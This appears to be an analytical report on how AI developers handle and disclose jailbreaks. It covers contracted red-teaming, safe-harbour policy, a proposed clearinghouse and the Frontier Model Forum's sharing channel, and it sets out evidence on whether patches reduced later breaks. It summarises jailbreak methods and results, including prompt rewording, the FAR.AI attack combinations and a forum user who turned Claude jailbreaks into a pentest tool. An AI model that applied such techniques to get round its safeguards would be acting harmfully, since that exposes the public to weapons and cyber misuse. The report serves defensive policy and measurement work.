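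According to Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired a testing company, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), to examine how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. A contractor can spend much longer on a model than someone hoping for a prize, and gets paid even if the safeguards hold. A failed attack is therefore more informative, because the developer knows that someone competent kept trying.

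A contractor who depends on developers for income has a reason not to embarrass them. Still, contractors' results aren't always flattering. Irregular's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking abilities, for example, was inconvenient for OpenAI. A developer can make paid testing more credible by agreeing in advance to let the contractor publish its main conclusions, whatever they are.

Developers also recruit people to break their models full time. OpenAI's job listing *Red Team Specialist* advertises a cybersecurity post in the team that detects and stops abuse of its products. Part of the job is to work out what capabilities the company's models could give real attackers. An employee can study logs, unreleased models and classifiers, and can retest a patch as engineers change it. But the public has to rely on the employer's account of what the employee found.

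### Pliny's dealings with developers

No AI developer has publicly confirmed hiring Pliny, the best-known public jailbreaker. In the 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Pliny said developers had been in touch and described doing contract work, including some red teaming, but didn't name any clients. Pliny also said they didn't believe any government agency or private contractor had tried to buy jailbreaks from them.

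In the Latent Space interview, Pliny's colleague, known as John V, mentioned that the two had done "some contracts" together. They lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers who favour publishing their methods and data. The contracts may have been with AI developers, but many other businesses also pay people to test chatbots and connected software.

There is better evidence that Pliny had support from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) named Pliny in announcing the firm's new grants. The grants were for work outside the major AI companies, so they aren't evidence that a developer paid Pliny.

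Hiring Pliny might not achieve what a developer wants. Pliny claims to be motivated by liberating models, and considers it a waste of time to treat guardrails as safety because an experienced attacker will quickly switch to another model. A tester with those views may be excellent at finding flaws but have little interest in helping to fix them. OpenAI banned Pliny in 2025 and later reversed the ban, which suggests the relationship has been uneasy on both sides.

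On 24 July 2026, Pliny announced that they had a universal technique and would withhold it for a disclosure period, a marked change from posting jailbreaks at launch. It is unclear which developers received the details, whether any of them replied, and whether anyone independent tested the technique. The announcement alone is therefore very weak evidence of how well it works.

Withholding a technique from the public only postpones the problem unless the affected developers have it and can work on a patch. A finder who withholds a technique could ask a trusted third party to test it and publish its success rate. They could also publish a hash of the prompt, a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the prompt but would later let them prove they had it on the day of the announcement.

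### Safe harbour

Testing a jailbreak means asking a model for forbidden material, which breaks most developers' rules. A researcher who reports one therefore admits to a violation, and the developer could close their account or, in principle, sue. A safe harbour removes that threat for people who test in good faith.

In March 2024, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that developers offer researchers a legal safe harbour, which would be a promise not to sue, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbour matters more often, because an automated system can close an account long before a lawyer looks at the case. The group suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, so that developers could not favour friendly ones.

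Several developers already had safe harbours for conventional security research, such as finding ways into other users' accounts, but most of these did not clearly cover jailbreaks. The group described OpenAI and Cohere as partial exceptions. OpenAI had extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities after seeing an early draft of the proposal, and Cohere permitted adversarial testing of its API. The exact scope of both policies was still uncertain.

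More than two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still consider the protection unclear. Many safe harbours apply only to research that a company's security programme covers, and those programmes often exclude jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the programmes at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all do. A researcher could follow every instruction in the security policy and still not be covered by the promise not to sue or ban them.

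Developers legitimately worry that someone seeking instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher once caught. Vetting researchers in advance reduces this risk but excludes people who find a jailbreak by accident. A developer could instead protect anyone who reports promptly, stops once they have enough evidence, and doesn't share the harmful output. Reviewers can check all three against the logs of a hosted model.

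### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint

Besides citing the lack of legal protection, they argue that most developers have no proper reporting channel, that existing bounties impose excessive secrecy, and that developers judge submissions by criteria the finder can't see. A high grade for a submission would be especially awkward for a developer that had boasted that outside testers failed to break the model.

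The paper suggests that fear of lawsuits could also lead developers to ignore reports. If a developer records that it knew about a dangerous flaw, someone harmed by the model could use that record to show negligence. The paper notes that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, but later withdrew its support.

That is evidence that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a jailbreak because of it. Ignoring reports would also be legally risky, because whoever reported the jailbreak still has a copy of the email, and a court might judge a company that never opened it more harshly than one that tried to fix the problem.

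Both authors have a stake in the argument. Barton-Cooper had his own report ignored, and Gleave's organisation does the sort of work they want developers to support. Still, readers can check the companies' published policies for most of the terms they criticise.

The claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to go is somewhat too strong, because Mozilla's 0DIN pays for jailbreaks that affect several companies' models, and CERT/CC passed Dave Kuszmar's ChatGPT jailbreak to OpenAI in 2024. However, 0DIN doesn't accept a jailbreak that works only on Grok, so it would not have helped someone whose email to xAI went unanswered. CERT/CC can contact a developer and publish a note, but it can't make the developer explain its patch.

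People who can't get a response from a developer may publish a jailbreak to force a fix. Anthropic has written that a malicious finder might also sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that terrorists are already interested in jailbreaks, citing reports that Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning.

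### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

The two authors want developers to make four changes straight away:

- Limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner.
- Publish the criteria for a high-severity jailbreak in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, ideally with an independent appeal.
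- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, instead of running short bounties on particular products.
- Regularly share jailbreaks and defences with other developers.

The first change looks easiest to justify because it keeps the dangerous material secret while letting the public learn that a flaw existed. The appeal would take more work, but the proposal includes a simple way to give it some force. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the independent expert, and the developer would publish how often that happened.

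One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse, to which a researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would check the researcher's identity, grade the finding against a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem. After that, the researcher could publish with credit and receive a bounty from the developers. The clearinghouse would also report how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

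CERT/CC has coordinated software vulnerabilities in much this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and will help only if developers respond to the reports.

The right waiting period would be hard to set. CERT/CC waited 45 days before publishing Kuszmar's jailbreak, while Anthropic took at most 18 days to retrain its classifier for Fable 5, though under exceptional pressure. A developer may need longer to retrain a model without damaging its ordinary abilities, but a jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chatbot may leak or be rediscovered within days. A clearinghouse could set a short default and extend it for developers that show they have already reduced the risk in some other way.

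Its collection of working jailbreaks would also be a target for thieves, and each additional developer it told would increase the chance of a leak. It would probably have to send developers only the jailbreaks that affected them, and keep the full prompts for the most dangerous cases on separate systems. If someone had already posted a jailbreak, it could help only by getting the details to other developers faster.

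### Sharing between developers

A jailbreak reported to one company may work on its rivals' models as well. The Frontier Model Forum set up a channel for passing on such findings in March 2025. All its member companies signed a voluntary agreement, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards;
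- threats, such as evidence about who is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

Before the agreement, the Forum had helped warn researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. Competing companies need legal arrangements to share such warnings regularly, because competition law restricts what they can discuss and each wants to protect its own technology. The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with members' lawyers and technical staff.

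The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have since used the channel to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. A shared collection of jailbreaks could be especially useful for training classifiers, since the receiving company can generate its own variants of each attack.

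The Forum says this has supported its members' safety work but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the companies exchanged, how quickly, or whether any company patched a model as a result. A company could sign the agreement and share very little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which it could do without revealing any jailbreak.

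The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this kind of exchange from incident reporting and incident response. It warns that combining them could produce a system too broad to act on or too narrow for useful oversight. The distinction matters for jailbreaks because most cause no known harm and so fall outside the incident reporting laws, but another developer could still use the technical details to protect its model.

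The other limit is the Forum's membership of six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and Moonshot, among others, are not members. In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

If a participant in Anthropic's closed bounty found a biological weapons jailbreak that also worked on Gemini and Grok, the NDA wouldn't clearly allow them to tell Google or SpaceXAI. Anthropic could warn Google through the Forum but wouldn't have to, and it would need another way to warn SpaceXAI. If the same person found a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 and reported it through HackerOne, they could contact all three companies themselves, though SpaceXAI might not answer.

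## Measuring whether a response reduced later breaks

If people post fewer jailbreaks after a developer responds to one, the model may have become harder to break, or the people who break models may have moved on to a newer release. Telling which requires measuring four outcomes separately: whether the original prompt still works, whether altered versions of it work, how much effort the next jailbreak takes, and how much harm a successful one can do.

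### Four outcomes and the data for each

The easiest outcome to check is whether the posted prompt still works. A tester needs the exact prompt, a fixed list of forbidden requests, and enough attempts before and after the patch to compare attack success rates. Outsiders can do this on a hosted model if somebody measured the success rate before the patch, but often the only earlier record is a screenshot.

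Testing variants takes more work, because somebody has to write them. Outsiders can write their own, but they don't know which ones the developer trained on, and they risk losing their accounts by sending hundreds of forbidden requests.

To measure how much effort the next jailbreak takes, testers of known skill have to record their hours, attempts or spending. The results must include the testers who failed, because leaving them out would make the model look easier to break than it is. A developer can count attempts in its logs but can't see how long they took to prepare. Outsiders mostly depend on organisations such as UK AISI to publish these figures.

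Harm is the hardest to measure because testers can estimate a jailbreak's capability gain, but they would also need to know what people did with the answers. The developer can see part of this in its logs, and victims and police may know more. The public rarely sees the logs or learns what victims and police know.

A response can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others. A text filter might completely block a famous prompt while the next jailbreak still takes five minutes to write. A model could also become ten times harder to break but twenty times more useful to an attacker, so total harm might rise.

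### Retests of ChatGPT's models in 2023

The clearest public retests date from 2023, when researchers could still use older, date-stamped versions of OpenAI's models through its API. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with and without the jailbreak that had the most user votes on the Jailbreak Chat website. They checked by hand whether each reply was a direct answer.

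| Model | Plain questions answered, March | Plain questions answered, June | Answered with jailbreak, March | Answered with jailbreak, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

The same public prompt lost more than half its effect on GPT-4 in three months and almost none on GPT-3.5, where a fall of four questions could easily be chance. GPT-4's fall is too large to be chance, but OpenAI may not have patched this prompt. GPT-4 had become more reluctant in general, giving an opinion on 97.6 per cent of survey questions in March and only 22.1 per cent in June. It had also become worse at following simple formatting instructions. A jailbreak prompt is itself a set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may resist it for reasons unrelated to safety.

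*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied many more prompts, 1,405 jailbreaks shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Five of them worked more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, though this doesn't show that it worked for all that time. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

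To see how long the prompts worked, Shen's team tried 55 of them, taken from the largest groups of similar prompts, on three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but 39 of the 55 succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time by November. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, because the November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. If so, the prompts triggered the safeguard whether or not the request was harmful.

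The researchers then reworded the prompts. Changing a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent. On average, they needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the blocked original. OpenAI's change still had some effect on the reworded prompts. The most effective kind of rewording brought the average success rate back up to only 38.8 per cent, well below the 67.1 per cent in June.

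Shen's team also tested 129 less common prompts. Their average success rate fell from 61.4 to 16.2 per cent between June and November. But three still worked more than 80 per cent of the time, and a developer that retested only the famous prompts would have missed them.

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that OpenAI had gradually begun to block older versions of one well-known prompt, but the newest version succeeded in all 200 attempts.

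These models are obsolete, and developers have since added much stronger safeguards. Comparable retests of posted prompts seem rare for current models. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them. They reasonably expected developers to have patched any widely circulated exact prompt, but they did not test this.

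### How long experts need

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Using a publicly known weakness, an expert took 10 minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

UK AISI credits progress of this kind to extra layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to developers' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed. It also doesn't say whether the same company made both systems, so some of the gap may reflect differences between developers rather than between model generations.

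The result also depends heavily on what testers ask for. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, the talk by UK AISI's Xander Davies, testers needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. This 30-fold difference is almost as large as the one between the two generations. Davies says this is why a model can look robust in its system card and still embarrass its developer on launch day. The developer may have concentrated on weapons questions, while the person posting on social media only wanted something offensive.

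The time needed to break a model also varies by developer. Davies's team broke some of the latest models in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in 2026 the team took around six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier seven-hour result came from a biology test, so the difference doesn't show that safeguards became slightly weaker.

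UK AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. When it compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This makes it more likely that the improvement came from work on safeguards.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measures effort in money. Its toolkit contains 67 techniques: 23 basic ways to present a forbidden request, 21 additions that may strengthen them, 17 ways to transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 follow-up messages. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. By July 2026, FAR.AI had run 1,500 of them on each model.

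The attacks had to obtain answers to 360 harmful requests, which FAR.AI calls attacker goals. There were 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical questions with little legitimate use, and the other half stated a harmful purpose more openly.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in an area, then on at least 12 of another 24. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted those that worked on at least 54 as universal jailbreaks.

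An AI model graded the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. The researchers compared its grades with human labels on 600 answers. It counted 2.3 per cent of the failed jailbreaks as successes but missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones, so the totals below are probably too low.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
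|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The lowest cost of jailbreaking the two strongest models is about 240 times that for Grok 4.5. These figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and combines techniques at random. A criminal without the software would have to build it first. An expert would do much better than random search, since 77 per cent of expert-guided attacks on Grok worked, compared with 6.3 per cent of random ones.

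A result of zero does not rule out a large number of universal jailbreaks. If 0.3 per cent of the possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a set of 100 million attacks, 0.3 per cent is 300,000 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which take more resources but work better against strong safeguards. Other testers have found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol.

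Timm's team also tested three earlier models, which allows a rare comparison between versions. Expert-guided attacks found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more overall. Measuring only biology would therefore have shown a clear improvement, even though the full results show little progress or even a decline.

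The same comparison can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI improved, because their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test. The researchers would need harder attacks to see a difference.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent that July. The explanation fits their results and UK AISI's, but it covers a long programme of work, so a developer can't use it to determine how much any single patch achieved.

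### What a 99 per cent success rate means

If a patch stops 99 per cent of attempts to use a jailbreak and someone makes 100 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The patch is still useful, because a success takes 100 attempts on average, compared with 10 for a patch that stops 90 per cent.

An attacker with a script can easily make 100 attempts. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI's testers used software to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed chatbot until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

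Few organisations publish both the number of attempts and the number of successes. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. If each behaviour came from a separate attempt, about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. At that rate, someone making 20 independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success. The rate is an average, though, and could combine some very weak models with much stronger ones.

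The measured success rate also depends on how testers count repeated attempts. In May 2024, UK AISI reported that four models gave harmful responses in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when testers used the same attack patterns five times in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. If testers counted a case as harmful after one success in five, an attack that worked 37 per cent of the time on each attempt would have had a 90 per cent success rate.

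Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 1 per cent of wordings always work and the rest never do. Someone who tries ten wordings ten times each has made 100 attempts, but their chance of success is only 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent for the Fable 5 patch does not show whether the remaining cases were scattered at random or shared a feature that an attacker could use repeatedly.

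Attackers can also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Once someone posts a wording that works, others can copy it instead of searching for their own. After a public jailbreak, the developer therefore has to consider the total number of attempts by all users, not just the number by one person.

Account bans reduce the number of attempts. If the developer closes each account after 20 attempts, a user with one account has about an 18 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.99²⁰). With five accounts, the same person can make 100 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63 per cent.

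Monitoring can limit what an attacker does after a successful attempt. An attacker who needs the model's help throughout a long cyberattack may lose access halfway through, but monitoring comes too late if the attacker needed only a single dangerous answer.

### From a forum post to an attack tool

A jailbreak may remain useful long after people first share it. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), a report for the security company Cato Networks, describes the activity of Trim, a Russian-speaking user of a cybercrime forum. On 13 March 2026 (31 March according to Infosecurity Magazine), Trim posted six methods for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. On 21 June, Trim advertised AI Pentest Checker, a tool that automatically looks for weaknesses in websites. Maor reports that Trim built it on the techniques from the earlier post, using Claude Opus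 4.8, the open-weight model GLM-5 and 14 conventional scanning programs.

If the advertisement was accurate, Anthropic had still not blocked Trim's methods, or close variants of them, about three months after the original post. The methods may also have kept working after a change of model, since Opus 4.8 was probably newer than the model Trim discussed in March. But most of these details come from Trim, who was looking for business partners, and Maor does not report testing the tool. It is unclear whether anyone paid for it, since Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers.

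Maor emphasizes Trim's use of a modified system prompt leaked from Fable 5. He describes the prompt as the primary mechanism for telling the model what it must never do, which probably overstates its importance because Fable 5 also has separate classifiers.

Maor reports that Trim bought access to Claude from an unofficial reseller for $4. At that price, replacing the five accounts in the earlier example would cost $20, so closing them would hardly slow an attacker down. A developer may need to act against the resellers as well as the accounts.

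Trim's March post also listed other models to try when Claude refused, including an open-weight model with its refusals removed. If Anthropic had blocked all six methods, its logs might have shown complete success while Trim's users continued with another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security therefore depends greatly on the weakest advanced model an attacker can reach. A developer can measure whether it has protected its own model, but this doesn't show whether it has prevented an attack.

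### Harm from a successful jailbreak

Each successful jailbreak may do more harm as models become more capable. UK AISI recently switched off the safeguards on three OpenAI models and tested them on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

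No human defenders were watching the network during the test, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. UK AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Still, a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards from GPT-6.2 Astra could give an attacker abilities that the same jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol would not. OpenAI would have to make such jailbreaks rarer just to keep the overall risk the same.

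Some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, which limits the harm they can do. Timm's team cites recent research suggesting that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. UK AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks obtained information almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. Developers therefore can't rely on jailbroken answers being poor.

UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are worthwhile even if they eventually fail, because the delay gives defenders time to prepare. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to know when criminals first obtained a capability and what defenders had done by then. They can't learn either of these from a developer's attack success rates.

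### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

Developers often release a new model and new safeguards together. If the next jailbreak takes longer, the cause may be the new classifier, different training, or a model that follows unusual instructions less readily. Chen and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4, and UK AISI's two unnamed systems may have differed in many more ways.

The number of people trying to jailbreak a model also changes over time. Suppose 1,000 people try in its launch week and 20 succeed. A month later, only 50 people try in a week, and one succeeds. The number of new jailbreaks has fallen by 95 per cent, but the success rate is still 2 per cent, so anyone counting social media posts would wrongly conclude that the model had become much harder to jailbreak.

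Skilled jailbreakers may also prefer a famous or supposedly secure model, while beginners choose an easy one. A developer that advertises strong safeguards could therefore attract better attackers and look worse. Some people will keep a jailbreak secret or sell it, particularly if they expect a ban for posting it, so public jailbreaks could fall while private ones rise.

Developers could correct for some of this by publishing how many accounts tried a technique, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. They generally keep these figures private. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 was a partial exception, but it was a one-off test of a demonstration system.

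A better test would change only the safeguards. A developer could randomly divide equally skilled testers into two groups, give one group the old safeguards and the other the new ones, and pay everyone by the hour. Neither group would know which version it had. The developer would then compare how long testers in each group took to find a universal jailbreak. For anyone who ran out of time, it would record the number of hours they spent without finding one.

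### Evidence for each response

In the table below, "measured" means a published test found an improvement, even if only in a laboratory. "Plausible" means there is good reason to expect an improvement, but no published test reliably isolates the response's effect. "Unknown" means there is neither a test nor good reason to expect an improvement.

Most of the measurements for patches come from the *Rapid Response* experiments. No test has reliably measured how any of the responses changes the effort needed for the next break. The later tests of Constitutional Classifiers came closest, but they produced too few serious jailbreaks for a reliable comparison. The row for suspension describes the model after it returns without a patch, since no prompt can work while it is offline.

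| Response | The same prompt fails | Variants fail | The next break costs more | A break does less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Measured | Measured, but weak | Unknown | Unknown |
| System prompt change | Plausible | Plausible | Unknown | Unknown |
| Classifier update | Measured | Measured | Plausible | Plausible |
| Retraining the model | Measured | Plausible | Plausible | Unknown |
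| Removing a shared tool | Unknown | Unknown | Plausible for unskilled users | Unknown |
| Account bans and usage limits | Unknown | Unknown | Plausible | Plausible |
| Suspending the model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Public statement alone | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Private reports and testing before launch | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Unknown |
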